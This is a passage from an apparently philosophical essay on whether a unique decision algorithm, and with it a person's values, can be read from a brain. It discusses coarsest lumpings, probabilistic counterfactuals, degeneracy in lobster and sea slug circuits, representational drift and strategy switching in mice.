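*Invariant synchrony subspaces of sets of matrices* (2019) proves a general version that covers several transition matrices at once, so it applies to a system with a separate matrix for each input. It also gives a procedure that groups states by output, splits any group whose members differ in their probability of entering some group, and repeats the splitting until no group needs it. The procedure never separates two states that belong together in some valid lumping, so it stops at the coarsest such lumping.

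With the original table, the procedure stops immediately at two groups. If a2 instead moves to the b group with probability 0.2, the procedure first splits a1 from a2. It must then split b1 from b2, because b1 moves to a1 with probability 0.3 and b2 does so with probability 0.1. This one small discrepancy makes the original four-state chain the coarsest lumping. The same could happen in a brain. The theorem guarantees a unique answer, but that answer might be the complete physics of the brain, which would fail Ku's compression criterion.

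The method in *Efficient and Modular Coalgebraic Partition Refinement* (2018) finds the answer in time proportional to (m + n) log n for n states and m transitions. Brains have far too many states for this to help in practice. Even if each of the 31,346 neurons in the simulated block of rat cortex could only be on or off, the block would have about 10^9436 states. This is not an objection in principle to Ku's proposal, which assumes unlimited computation.

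### What the coarsest lumping discards

For deterministic machines, the coarsest lumping that preserves outputs depends only on behavior. It groups two states if they would give the same outputs for every possible sequence of future inputs. Given the same input, grouped states move to states that also belong together, so the grouping is a lumping. Any coarser grouping would merge states whose outputs differ for some sequence of inputs. The result is the minimal machine, which is the same for all machines with the same input-output behavior, apart from states they can never reach. The machine that tests whether a number is prime and prints zero either way shrinks to a single state, as does a diner who carefully weighs every dish but would order the soup in any circumstances.

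Chalmers used this fact to pose a dilemma. Suppose a system implements two automata that both suffice for its behavior, one of which implements the other. It seems plausible that the simpler automaton is responsible for the system's mental properties, and that the rest is irrelevant detail. But two systems that behave alike always share a simpler automaton that suffices for their behavior, so they would have the same mental properties, which is the behaviorism that functionalists meant to avoid. Chalmers concluded that we must reject either the plausible principle or the idea that finite automata are the basis of cognition. Anyone who takes the coarsest lumping to be a person's decision algorithm has accepted the principle and faces the same problem. The theorem yields a unique algorithm by discarding the features of the brain on which rival algorithms might disagree.

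This result is slightly weaker when chance is involved. Suppose two diners sit in silence for a minute and then order tea or coffee with equal probability. One tosses a mental coin on sitting down and sticks with the outcome, and the other tosses it at the moment of speaking. No one could tell them apart from a record of their orders. But halfway through the minute, the early decider is either in a state that is certain to lead to tea or in one that is certain to lead to coffee, while the late decider is in a state that leads to each with probability 0.5. Bisimulation keeps these states separate, so the early decider's algorithm contains something like an intention that the late decider's lacks. In a deterministic machine, states whose futures look the same have successors whose futures look the same. In a probabilistic machine, two states can have the same overall mixture of futures even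 though their successors' futures differ, and bisimulation treats such states as different.

It is less clear whether what remains contains beliefs and preferences or only a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action after each history of inputs. Some differences in belief certainly remain. Suppose one diner thinks the fish is 80% likely to be fresh and values fresh fish at $5, while another thinks it is 40% likely and values fresh fish at $10. If stale fish is worth nothing to either, both will pay up to $4. Once they learn that the fish is fresh, one will pay up to $5 and the other up to $10, so bisimulation puts their present states in different groups. In general, it separates any two states that would lead to different behavior in some possible circumstances.

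The coarsest lumping doesn't divide a state into a belief and a preference, because its groups are unlabelled and have no parts. That division would have to come from Ku's other criteria, coherence and instrumental rationality, applied to little more than a policy. The timing of chance events could still help, as with the early decider, but most of the evidence that made it worth looking inside the brain would be gone. Sprevak distinguishes weakly equivalent systems, which compute the same function, from strongly equivalent ones, which also compute it in the same way. Much of cognitive science is about how a function is computed, and the coarsest lumping largely ignores this.

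One response is to count more things as outputs. Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, points out that psychologists often use reaction times to infer which procedure a person is using, and argues that a theory of implementation should cover timing. If the output includes the time taken to order the soup, the diner who weighs every dish no longer reduces to a single state. But a precise enough clock also detects millisecond differences caused by neural noise, and these require splitting the states further. The theorem gives one answer for each choice of outputs, but it doesn't determine whether the outputs should be words, muscle movements or heart rate.

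Chalmers's own response was to give states internal components, and one could try to lump each component separately. The "simple changes" then become less simple, because a probabilistic definition must also say how the components vary together. Suppose "wants tea" and "expects the kettle to be full" each flip with probability 0.1 per step. They flip together on 1% of steps if they are independent, but could do so on 10% if a shared fluctuation drives them, even though the probabilities for each component are the same in both cases. This matters for brains because neurons share some of their noise. The coarsest-lumping theorem doesn't help with the choice of components, since it covers groupings of whole states and doesn't give a unique way to divide a brain into parts.

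### Probabilities do not fix counterfactuals

Two people can also have the same probabilities but respond differently to the world. Let X be 1 if a person's friends are in a café and 0 if they aren't. Let Y be 1 if the person goes in and 0 if not, and let R be a fair random bit in the person's brain, drawn afresh each time. Ana's choice is Y = R, and Ben's is Y = X xor R, which is 1 if exactly one of X and R is 1.

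| R | X (friends there) | Ana: Y = R | Ben: Y = X xor R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Ana and Ben each go half the time, whether or not their friends are there. But if we hold R fixed and change X, Ana's choice never changes because she ignores company, while Ben's always changes because he seeks company on half of all occasions and avoids it on the other half.

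For a deterministic system, knowing what it would do in each state and with each input is enough to answer every question of this kind. Chalmers's counterfactual condition could therefore separate real implementations from accidental sequences. His wording, that the right transition must occur in "all (or perhaps most) situations", allows exceptions but does not involve probabilities. A probabilistic version might require only that the system would have the right transition probabilities if it were in the relevant state. Under that condition, both Ana and Ben implement the algorithm "toss a fair coin and ignore your friends", even though it describes Ben poorly.

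We could also require the brain to respond as the algorithm would with the noise held fixed. This stricter requirement distinguishes Ben from Ana, but it needs a mapping from the brain's noise to the algorithm's random draws. That is exact implementation again, with the noise as hidden state, and it has the same difficulties. The requirement also can't be tested in a living brain, because nobody can replay the noise in a person.

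Philosophers of computation have said little about which version they want. Miłkowski recommends admitting whatever models of computation computer science uses, and gives a general definition on which an algorithm determines a sequence of states for each valid input. Taken literally, that definition leaves no room for chance unless random draws count as inputs, in which case Ana and Ben run different algorithms. Chalmers leans the other way. He argues that a discrete simulation of a brain needn't reproduce what the brain does on a given occasion, as long as it does something the brain might have done had the background noise been slightly different. If we judge only by behavior, a simulation of Ana would meet that standard for Ben. But Chalmers was asking whether a simulation could have a mind, and inferring someone's values demands more of the theory.

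Bisimulation can sometimes distinguish Ana from Ben, depending on when R is settled. Suppose noise fixes R a few milliseconds before the friends come into view. If the algorithm's steps are that short, Ben's brain is already in one of two states when X arrives: one in which he will go in only if his friends are there, and one in which he will go in only if they aren't. Ana's brain is also in one of two states, but hers determine whether she will go in regardless of who is there. The coarsest lumping keeps all four states separate. If each step lasts a second, R is settled and the choice is made within a single random transition, so Ana and Ben get the same algorithm. Both descriptions of Ben match his brain's probabilities exactly at their own time scale, but only the one with short steps represents him as responding to his friends.

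## Degeneracy: different circuits with the same behavior

Ana and Ben go to the café equally often although they respond differently to company, and chance hides the difference. Even when chance plays no part, circuits that differ internally can behave the same way. Biologists have studied this most closely in the small circuits that drive rhythmic movements in crustaceans and sea slugs, because they can identify the same neuron in different animals.

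### Degeneracy and redundancy

A system is redundant when several copies of the same element perform one function, like two identical pumps on a water main. It is degenerate when structurally different elements perform the same function. A pump and a hilltop tank can both keep the taps running, but only the pump stops in a power cut. Ozkirli, Herzog and Jastrzębowska (2025), in *Computational complexity as a potential limitation on brain–behaviour mapping*, give the genetic code as the standard biological example. It has 64 three-letter "words" for only 20 amino acids, so several different words can specify the same one.

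The biologists Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally drew this contrast in 2001. Edelman had already worked with Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns on a way to measure both properties, published in 1999, which Paclet and Duprat (2026) explain in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*. It uses mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. To separate causes from mere correlations, the method injects noise into a chosen group of elements and measures how much information the group then shares with the output. Write I(k) for the average over all groups of k elements, and I(n) for the whole system of n elements. Redundancy R and degeneracy D are then

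R = n × I(1) − I(n)

D = Σ [I(k) − (k/n) × I(n)], summed over k from 1 to n.

Redundancy (R) is the sum of the elements' separate contributions minus their joint contribution. Degeneracy (D) compares the information each group of elements carries with the share it would carry if information grew in proportion to group size.

A small example without the injected noise shows how the two can differ. In one system, three elements are copies of a single bit, and that bit is the output. In the other, the output consists of two independent two-bit messages, A and B. One element carries A, another carries B, and the third records which bits of A and B differ. These three elements are all different, but any two of them are enough to recover the whole output.

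| System | I(1) | I(2) | I(3) | R | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and their difference | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Both systems can lose any one element without losing information about the output, and they have equal redundancy. The mixed system has twice the degeneracy because its elements also carry different information. The system of copies still has some degeneracy, so D ranks systems by degree rather than sorting them into two kinds.

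Paclet and Duprat argue that research on motor control still confuses the two properties. The field began with Nikolai Bernstein's observation that skilled blacksmiths moved their arms differently on every stroke while the hammer kept landing on the same spot. Researchers called this surplus of possible movements redundancy, and kept the word when they began to model spinal circuits, whose alternative solutions may not be interchangeable. Paclet and Duprat apply the criticism to a recent model from their own line of work. They think the word has also shaped the research. If all solutions are equivalent, nothing about them explains why the nervous system uses a particular one, so researchers look for an outside rule such as "choose the smoothest movement". If the solutions differ, the explanation may lie in the system's state and history. The article offers predictions but no new measurements,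 so this view remains a proposal.

One of its points applies directly to algorithms. Finding many circuits that produce the same behavior doesn't show whether they are interchangeable. To test that, researchers have to change the conditions and check whether the circuits still behave the same way.

### Twenty million lobster circuits

In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder produced the best-known list of this kind. They modelled the pyloric circuit, which moves muscles at the exit of a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in bursts in a fixed order that repeats about every 1.5 seconds. The researchers reduced the circuit to three model cells: a pacemaker and two followers, called LP and PY. In a healthy rhythm, the pacemaker bursts first, then LP, then PY.

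Seven inhibitory synapses connect the cells. The researchers gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from no connection to one strong enough to hold the receiving cell near a fixed voltage. They also used five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, each with its own mix of ion channels. They simulated all 20,250,000 circuits that can be made from the 150 combinations of cells and 135,000 combinations of synapse strengths.

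Of these, 4,047,375 (20%) produced bursts in the right order. The researchers then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. They measured 15 features of the real rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, and accepted a model circuit only if all 15 fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of the total. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them.

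Even among the 633 circuits that matched one chosen medium-speed circuit to within 10% on all 15 features, most synapses ranged from absent to very strong. A few properties mattered much more. The synapse from LP to PY was stronger than 3 nanosiemens (a unit of electrical conductance) in only 0.1% of the 452,516 circuits, and it is also weak in real animals. The speed of the rhythm depended mainly on which pacemaker the circuit had.

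These figures measure how many settings work in the model, not how much lobsters vary. The 2.2% is a share of a grid that the researchers chose, and evolution and development need not produce circuits across the whole grid. Nowotny, Szucs and colleagues made a similar criticism in *Models wagging the dog*. Drawing on their own experiments and models, they questioned whether a database of simulations can settle how real circuits are built, and concluded that the question remained open. In *Probing the Dynamics of Identified Neurons with a Data-Driven Modeling Approach*, Nowotny, Levi and Selverston (2008) found that identified neurons vary more when isolated than when connected to their circuit. Variation measured in separate cells may therefore overstate the variation that matters in a working circuit.

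Later evidence supports a moderate version of the original conclusion. Measurements show that ion channel densities in identified pyloric neurons differ greatly between individual animals (Stolting and Beer, 2026, *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*). Individual lobsters and crabs therefore produce similar rhythms with different channel densities, although nobody has shown that they use the whole range that works in the model.

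As Prinz and her colleagues pointed out, the database is also limited because they tested each circuit under one set of conditions. A real pyloric circuit must also work while chemicals called neuromodulators alter its cells and synapses, and this requirement might rule out many of the 452,516 solutions.

### Disturbing circuits that behave alike

*Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a 2025 modelling study of the same circuit, started with 100 versions that had similar rhythms but very different settings. The researchers randomly altered either the strengths of the seven synapses or the 27 conductances within the cells, by up to 100%, and counted how often the rhythm survived. Every version tolerated changes to its synapses better than changes to its cells. The versions differed in how much change they could tolerate, even though their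 original rhythms were similar.

Stolting and Beer asked whether such circuits can repair themselves. Neurons can adjust their own excitability when they have been too active or too quiet, but each neuron detects only its own average activity, not the order in which the cells fire. They used simulated evolution to produce many three-cell circuits with a pyloric order, disturbed them, and searched for self-adjustment rules that would restore the order. They found successful rules for some circuits, but no perfect rule was possible for others. Repair worked when every setting that a circuit could reach and that produced the target activity levels also produced the right order. If a wrongly ordered circuit could have the same average activity, the cells could not detect the mistake.

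Real circuits also fail in different ways. In *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction*, Gorur-Shandilya, Cronin and colleagues (2022) analyzed recordings from the isolated nervous systems of 426 crabs. Some of the nervous systems were undisturbed, while others were exposed to changes in temperature or acidity or cut off from their usual neuromodulators. The rhythm was regular in 57% of the 20-second samples. Failures in the rest included LP skipping beats, LP falling silent while the pacemaker kept bursting, and irregular firing throughout the circuit.

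Powell, Marder and Nusbaum (2021) compared two circuits that produce similar gastric mill rhythms in crabs through separate cellular and synaptic mechanisms. Both circuits arise in the same cluster of neurons, one when the experimenter stimulates a particular neuron and the other when the experimenter bathes the cluster in a certain peptide. Adding a hormone made the rhythms diverge, although it activated the same electrical current in the same neuron in both circuits. Stimulating a sensory neuron affected both rhythms similarly, although the neuron acted through different synapses in each circuit.

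A test with only the sensory neuron would have made the two circuits look equivalent. This is why Paclet and Duprat treat degeneracy as a relation between a system, an output and a disturbance. They compare it to solubility, because whether salt dissolves depends on the liquid but is an objective fact for any given liquid.

### A hidden difference between sea slugs

In the sea slug *Tritonia*, researchers have traced a hidden difference of this kind to a single synapse. The slug escapes from a predatory sea star's touch by bending its whole body back and forth. Three types of neuron generate this rhythm. One of them, C2, excites another, VSI, whose long axon crosses from one side of the brain to the other through a bundle of fibres called the commissure.

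In *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2014) cut this commissure in 11 slugs and performed sham operations on 11 others. The two groups swam alike before the operation. Afterwards, one slug with a cut commissure could not swim, while another made five bends, compared with six for its sham-operated partner. The standard deviation of the number of bends, as a share of the mean, rose from 0.21 to 0.64 in the injured group and changed little in the controls.

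The explanation is that VSI can start a spike at either end of its axon, and C2 acts on both ends. At the end near VSI's cell body, C2 also has an inhibitory effect, whose strength varies between animals. While the commissure is intact, strong inhibition there does little harm because VSI can fire from the far end. Cutting the commissure removes the far end, and an animal with strong inhibition then has no good alternative site for starting spikes. In 26 isolated brains, the strength of the inhibition accounted for 44% of the variation in how badly the cut disrupted the rhythm.

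Sakurai and colleagues then changed the synapse artificially with a dynamic clamp, a device that measures a neuron's voltage and injects the current that a chosen synapse would produce. In isolated brains with an intact commissure, extra inhibition had no detectable effect on the number of bursts. With the commissure blocked, extra inhibition increased the average loss of bursts from 25% to 58%, and removing inhibition brought the rhythm almost back to normal. This is good evidence that the synapse helped cause the difference between animals.

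The difference is not completely hidden, because removing inhibition from an intact circuit lengthened the rhythm by about a quarter. The synapse is therefore silent only over part of its range. The difference may also reflect each slug's history rather than a fixed trait, a possibility that Tamvacakis, Lillvis and colleagues (2022) raise in *The Consistency of Gastropod Identified Neurons Distinguishes Intra-Individual Plasticity From Inter-Individual Variability*. If so, the same animal might respond differently to the injury at another time.

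### Which interventions must an algorithm survive?

These experiments show that circuits with different wiring can implement the same algorithm. If each moment of a pyloric rhythm is labeled by the cell that most recently began a burst, all 4,047,375 circuits with the right order implement the same three-state algorithm, in which the pacemaker's state is followed by LP's, then PY's, then the pacemaker's again. Similar behavior doesn't guarantee the same algorithm, either. The two gastric mill circuits have similar outputs, but an algorithm detailed enough to predict the hormone's effect must be different for each.

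Whether two circuits share an algorithm therefore depends on whether we require the algorithm to hold only for ordinary inputs or also under lesions, heat and drugs.

There is a good case for the narrow requirement. Two laptops can run the same program even if one crashes at a temperature the other tolerates. If machines that break differently had to count as running different algorithms, probably no two physical systems would share one, and multiple realizability would be ruled out by definition. Breakdowns are also a poor guide to values. If a slug can want to get away from a sea star at all, cutting its commissure may not weaken that desire. Similarly, someone who loses their speech to a stroke may still want the things they used to ask for.

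The agreement condition, f(T(b)) = A(f(b)), may also seem to support the narrow requirement, because it covers every brain state b but holds the transition function T fixed. If an experimenter forces a neuron to fire, b changes, and the algorithm A must match what follows. Cutting a nerve seems to replace T, so whether the damaged brain still follows A would be a separate question.

This works only if the wiring belongs to T and not to b. But Ku's proposal starts from a complete physical model, in which a brain's state includes its wiring. A brain with a severed commissure is then another state b, and T is the physics that applies to all brains. Taken literally, "every brain state" includes brains after strokes and under anaesthesia, and no interesting decision algorithm holds in all of them. Someone has to limit the states that the mapping f covers. Ku's criteria conflict here, because leaving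 out rare breakdowns makes the algorithm more compact, but the ambition criterion favors explaining as much as possible.

There are also reasons to prefer the wide requirement. If only ordinary inputs and outputs counted, a theorist could again reduce a deterministic brain to its minimal machine. Internal interventions recover some of the information lost in that reduction. It is also hard to say where ordinary conditions end. The hormone that separated the two gastric mill rhythms is a chemical signal rather than an injury, and people make decisions when they are tired, hungry, feverish or caffeinated.

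Suppose two diners always skip dessert when rested, but after a sleepless night one of them orders it. If sleep loss is an ordinary condition, their algorithms differ, and the one who orders dessert may value restraint only when rested. If sleep loss is a kind of damage, they could share an algorithm that sometimes malfunctions in one of them. The neural facts are the same on both descriptions. Ku's procedure has to correct for a person's bad decisions, and it cannot identify them without distinguishing the algorithm from interference with it.

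The choice becomes easier if we distinguish the interventions under which an algorithm must still hold from those that can provide evidence about it. An algorithm should still hold after any intervention that puts the brain into a state the algorithm includes. If it has a variable for wanting tea and an experimenter switches on the corresponding neural state, the later steps should follow as the algorithm specifies. The algorithm need not hold after an intervention that destroys the machinery for those steps, but the result can still show how the intact system worked.

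In the slug experiments, the lesion revealed a difference that was already present in uninjured circuits. Among 69 isolated brains with an intact commissure, VSI's spikes started only at the far end in 17, only at the near end in 5, and at both ends at different times in 47. Injury tended to disrupt the rhythm less in the near-end brains than in the far-end ones. An algorithm with a variable for the spike's starting point must distinguish these animals even before the lesion, but one that describes only the order of the body's bends need not. The lesion doesn't determine whether a decision algorithm should include this difference.

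This rule excludes most gross damage without limiting the evidence to ordinary behavior. It still leaves the theorist some choice, because they need a candidate algorithm before they can say which interventions produce states defined in that algorithm. Two candidates with different variables will pass different tests, and a brain may satisfy both. Hormones and fatigue are also hard to classify, because each could be a state the algorithm should include or a disturbance of the machinery that runs it.

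### From rhythms to human decisions

Rhythm-generating circuits are convenient to study partly because their behavior is easier to describe than human decisions. A pyloric circuit has one main job, and 15 numbers describe how well it does that job. A human decision depends on beliefs, memories and an open-ended range of situations, so there is no comparable list of features that two brains would have to match.

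This difference might make degeneracy less extensive in decisions. Paclet and Duprat discuss the idea that fewer systems can perform a more demanding task. The lobster database fits this idea, since the share of successful circuits fell from 20% to 2.2% when the researchers required all 15 features instead of just the order of the bursts. A brain that must respond sensibly to thousands of situations faces far more constraints than a circuit that repeats one cycle. But a smaller set of solutions can still include very different ones, and a human brain has vastly more components with which to satisfy the constraints. Finding out how these effects balance would require evidence beyond the lobster model.

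The robustness results may not apply to the cortex either. All the synapses in the pyloric model are inhibitory, and the 2025 study notes that changes to excitatory synapses could have larger effects. It calls for similar tests on models of the cortex and hippocampus, where a good measure of performance is harder to find.

Studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind briefly, provide more direct evidence of degeneracy in people, although they do not concern preferences. In studies cited by Ozkirli and colleagues, people performed the same task with different strategies and used different brain regions. In another study, the same person's strategy could vary between tasks meant to measure the same ability. These differences go beyond the variation in lobster synapses, because someone who remembers a pattern by picturing it is plausibly following a different procedure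 from someone who describes it in words.

A failure to match brain activity to behavior is weaker evidence. Ozkirli and colleagues imagine an animal with 60 neurons that always lifts one limb for red and the other for green. If combinations of all 60 neurons encoded the colors, researchers might never find the rule in their recordings. When neuroscientists cannot find a common pattern across people, those people may be using different algorithms or sharing one whose neural code is too complex to recognize. Ku's assumption of unlimited computation and complete physical knowledge would rule out only the second possibility.

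Human brains can also differ in ways that ordinary life does not reveal. Paclet and Duprat recall that doctors long believed cutting the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain, had no effect on behavior. Researchers found deficits only when they presented sights and other sensory inputs to one half at a time, which required no further damage or drugs. Choices could conceal similar differences, and carefully designed questions might reveal some of them without intervening on the brain. For instance, two people who always choose alike between familiar meals may disagree about an unfamiliar one because one has been choosing by taste and the other by habit.

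## One brain, changing realizers

Degeneracy also occurs within a single brain, where it is a more direct problem for reading values from an algorithm. Two people with different circuits can each have their own implementation mapping, but one person's mapping has to cover everything that person's brain does.

Suppose someone has wanted tea every afternoon for ten years. The neurons active when they want it may change from month to month. Their brain may also contain two pathways that can each produce the want. In both cases, different physical states of one brain realize the same function. This is within-brain multiple realization, and the algorithm can stay the same throughout. But the person may also choose tea by taste on some afternoons and out of habit on others. Choosing by taste and choosing out of habit are different procedures, so switching between them changes the algorithm.

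### Representational drift

In representational drift, the neurons that respond to something gradually change although the animal's surroundings and behavior seem to stay the same. *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* explains that drift accumulates over days and weeks, whereas ordinary noise fluctuates around an average.

The best-known recordings come from the parietal cortex, which helps link what an animal sees to what it does. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Reorganization of Neuronal Activity Patterns in Parietal Cortex*, followed five mice for about a month as they ran through a virtual T-shaped maze. White or black walls at the start indicated which way to turn at the end. The mice had already mastered the task, and their performance stayed mostly stable. On a given day, about 29% of active neurons carried information about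 the type of trial, but only about 2% of neurons did so on every day the researchers could identify them. Over several weeks, the overlap between the informative groups fell towards the level expected if neurons had exchanged roles at random. Most changes were gains or losses of a preference, and only about 5% of cells switched their preference to the opposite type of trial.

The mice needed this activity to do the task. When the researchers silenced the area with light in other trained mice, correct turns fell from about 85% to just above chance, although the silencing may have spread to neighboring areas.

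Some researchers suspected that early reports of drift arose because electrodes had slipped and begun to record different cells. Driscoll and colleagues used imaging instead, matched cells by their positions and neighbors, and left out any day when they were unsure of a cell's identity. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes a meeting of about 100 neuroscientists at which five initially voted that drift was mostly an artifact of measurement or poor analysis. By the end, nobody definitely held that view.

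The objection that animals' behavior changes in ways nobody measures has lasted longer. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* found that changes in behavior and internal state, such as running and arousal, can alter activity across the whole brain, even in areas that don't respond reliably to the images shown. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, tracked the eyes of 14 people who looked freely at the same pictures in six sessions over about three weeks. The more time passed between two sessions, the more people differed in where they looked. When the researchers brightened the parts of each picture that a person had looked at and fed the result to an artificial network with fixed connections, the network's activity drifted too. They did not record brain activity, so the experiment shows that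 changes in gaze could cause drift but not how much of it they cause.

Two more tightly controlled experiments suggest that behavior only partly explains the drift. *Hippocampal representations drift in stable multisensory environments* (2025) used virtual reality to keep sights and other sensations constant for mice, and found that differences in surroundings or behavior had no detectable effect on the rate of drift. It recorded from place cells, neurons that fire when the animal is in a particular spot. According to IFLScience's *Memories of places drift in the brain*, only 164 of 391 place cells had the same preferred spots on day 5 as on day 1.

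Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, followed more than 110,000 neurons in six mice for 47 days. The mice walked around a figure-8 maze while attached to a robotic arm that recorded their position, speed and force. The correlation between activity patterns at the same spot in the maze was 0.47 for neighboring sessions but only 0.12 for the sessions furthest apart in time. It declined with a time constant of about 9.5 sessions, or roughly 33 days, which rose to about 40 days after the researchers statistically removed the effects of measured behavior. The reward moved from the left side of the maze to the right after the tenth session, so some of the later change may reflect the changed task.

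As of late 2026, there is no serious doubt that drift exists, but its causes are still uncertain. *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits* reviews theories that attribute it to noisy learning, to a slow search for more efficient patterns, or to the storage of new memories over old ones. In *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift*, GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) reduced drift in one part of the hippocampus by inhibiting cells in another part that feeds into it. This is evidence that circuits regulate drift and that it does not come only from random changes in the drifting cells.

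The amount of drift also depends on what the neurons represent. *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* notes that responses to simple visual features and learned movements are quite stable, while responses to smells drift unless the animal encounters those smells often. Representations of preferences could fall anywhere in this range.

If the neurons change, something has to keep behavior steady. Driscoll and colleagues tested a fixed readout, a rule that infers the type of trial from the neurons' activity using unchanging weights. It still did better than chance after more than a week, but the mice themselves performed far above chance. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in simple artificial networks, internal activity can pass through many arrangements without affecting the output, and that a readout fitted to the first arrangement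 soon fails. The brain may therefore keep adjusting the synapses that pass the activity on.

A readout may not need to change as neural activity drifts. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, propose that much of drift comes from changes in how easily cells fire, with no change in the synapses. In their model, a readout fitted to one day's activity does badly on other days, but one fitted to many days works almost as well as possible on all of them. The virtual-reality experiment gives their proposal about excitability some indirect support, since the cells that fired more easily drifted less.

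### A spare route in the sea slug

The sea slug *Tritonia* has a second route from neuron C2 to neuron VSI even before injury. Cutting the commissure impairs the slug's escape swim because C2 loses its main means of exciting VSI. In a follow-up study, *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit*, Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2016) found that 11 of 13 injured slugs swam better again within a day. One slug that could not swim at all after the cut managed five body bends after five hours and seven after 19 hours.

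C2 can also excite VSI indirectly, through unidentified neurons. These indirect connections exist in uninjured slugs but normally contribute little. To separate the two routes, the researchers bathed isolated brains in a salt solution that suppresses indirect signals. Direct connections had also changed by the next day, but those changes did not predict which brains recovered. With the indirect signals included, the change in how strongly VSI responded to C2 and DSI, the third type of neuron in the circuit, accounted for 67% of the variation in recovery. This correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than the artificial-synapse experiments on the original injury.

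Only 23 of 51 isolated brains recovered well, and in 11 of the others the rhythm got worse. Having a second route therefore doesn't guarantee that a brain can keep running the same algorithm.

People may also have more than one neural route to the same task. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, discusses brain scans by Cathy Price and Karl Friston of people doing tasks that depend on meaning, such as naming pictures. Some patients did these tasks normally despite damage to the areas that were active in healthy people. Entirely different areas were active in the patients, so Price and Friston concluded that none of the usual areas is necessary.

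### Mice that switch strategies

A change of strategy can be hard to detect in behavior. *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making* (Ashwood, Roy and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the choices of 37 mice trained to turn a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. Trained mice make mistakes even when the pattern is easy to see. The standard model assumes that these lapses are equally likely on every trial, regardless of what happened on earlier ones. Ashwood and colleagues compared it with a model in which the mouse is always in one of several hidden states. Each state has its own rule for how the pattern, a bias to one side and the previous trial affect the choice, and its own probabilities of switching to the other states.

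A model with three states predicted choices better than the coin-toss model in all 37 mice. Most mice had an engaged state, in which they relied on the pattern, and two biased states, one favoring the left and the other the right. One mouse was correct on 90% of trials when engaged and on about 60% otherwise. It was engaged on 69% of trials, and it changed state at least once in about 71% of its 90-trial sessions. Each state persisted from one trial to the next with probability 0.94 to 0.98, which implies average runs of 17 to 50 trials. If the mouse had engaged independently on each trial with probability 0.69, its engaged runs would have averaged about three trials.

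Both models can produce exactly the same psychometric curve, the graph of how often an animal chooses the right-hand side at each strength of the stimulus. A researcher therefore needs the order of the choices to tell a mouse that switches strategies from one that lapses at random. In 900 trials not used to fit the models, one mouse's choices were about 2 × 10^24 times more probable under the three-state model than under the coin-toss model.

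The evidence that animals switch strategies is stronger than the evidence for any particular list of strategies. Ashwood and colleagues chose three states for simplicity, although four or five fitted slightly better. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* used four, two engaged and two disengaged, when the more likely side of the screen changed during the session. *Diurnal rhythms of choice* replaced the rule within each state with one in which rats accumulate evidence until it reaches a threshold. The new model yielded similar states and predicted choices about equally well, so the choices alone did not show which procedure the rats followed.

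The brain may also run several strategies at once. Neuroscience News' *One Brain, Multiple and Simultaneous Alternative Decision Strategies* describes an experiment in which Fanny Cazettes and colleagues found that mouse brains can compute alternative strategies in parallel. A switch in strategy might then change only which result controls the animal's behavior. The mouse's strategies are parallel algorithms, unlike the slug's two routes, which serve the same step of one rhythm.

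### The dispute over multiple realization

Philosophers disagree about whether such findings are examples of multiple realization. Figdor argues that neuroscientists already have a suitable concept in degeneracy, in which different structures perform the same cognitive function in different individuals, or in one individual at different times or at the same time. She would not count two duplicate brain areas, just as a pair of kidneys would not count. People can read by recognizing whole words or by sounding them out, and a cautious rule would treat these as two functions. Under that rule, multiple realization requires different structures to carry out the same strategy, so a mouse's switch out of its engaged state would not qualify.

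Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro's stricter test requires the structures to differ in ways that are relevant to how they perform the function, so ordinary differences between individuals are not enough. Most drift would probably fail this test, because when one parietal neuron takes over from another, it seems to do the same job in the same way. The slug is a better candidate, since a direct connection and a chain of extra neurons excite VSI in different ways.

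In *Does Neuroplasticity Support the Hypothesis of Multiple Realizability?*, Maimon and Hemmo (2022) argue that the brain's capacity to reorganize itself provides no examples of multiple realization, because reorganization unmasks existing mechanisms. For instance, when sighted people wore blindfolds for several days, their visual cortex began to respond during touch tasks such as reading braille, and stopped almost as soon as the blindfolds came off. New connections could not have grown and vanished so quickly. They give a similar account of language after a stroke, when areas in the right half of the brain become active because the damaged left half no longer inhibits them.

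A mechanism that existed beforehand can still count as a second realizer. A house with a gas boiler and an electric heater has two ways of keeping warm even if the builder installed both on the same day. Maimon and Hemmo's conclusion depends more on their other requirement, that the realizers share no relevant physical property. Few neural examples could meet it, because neurons share so much of their chemistry.

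The philosopher Rosa Cao reaches a related conclusion, arguing that a mental state's function limits what can physically realize it more than Putnam and his followers thought. She thinks this becomes clearer as neuroscientists discover how much brain states do. A state that only has to make someone reach for a cup could have many realizers. If it must also act at the right speed, respond to hormones and change with learning, far fewer physical states will be able to realize it.

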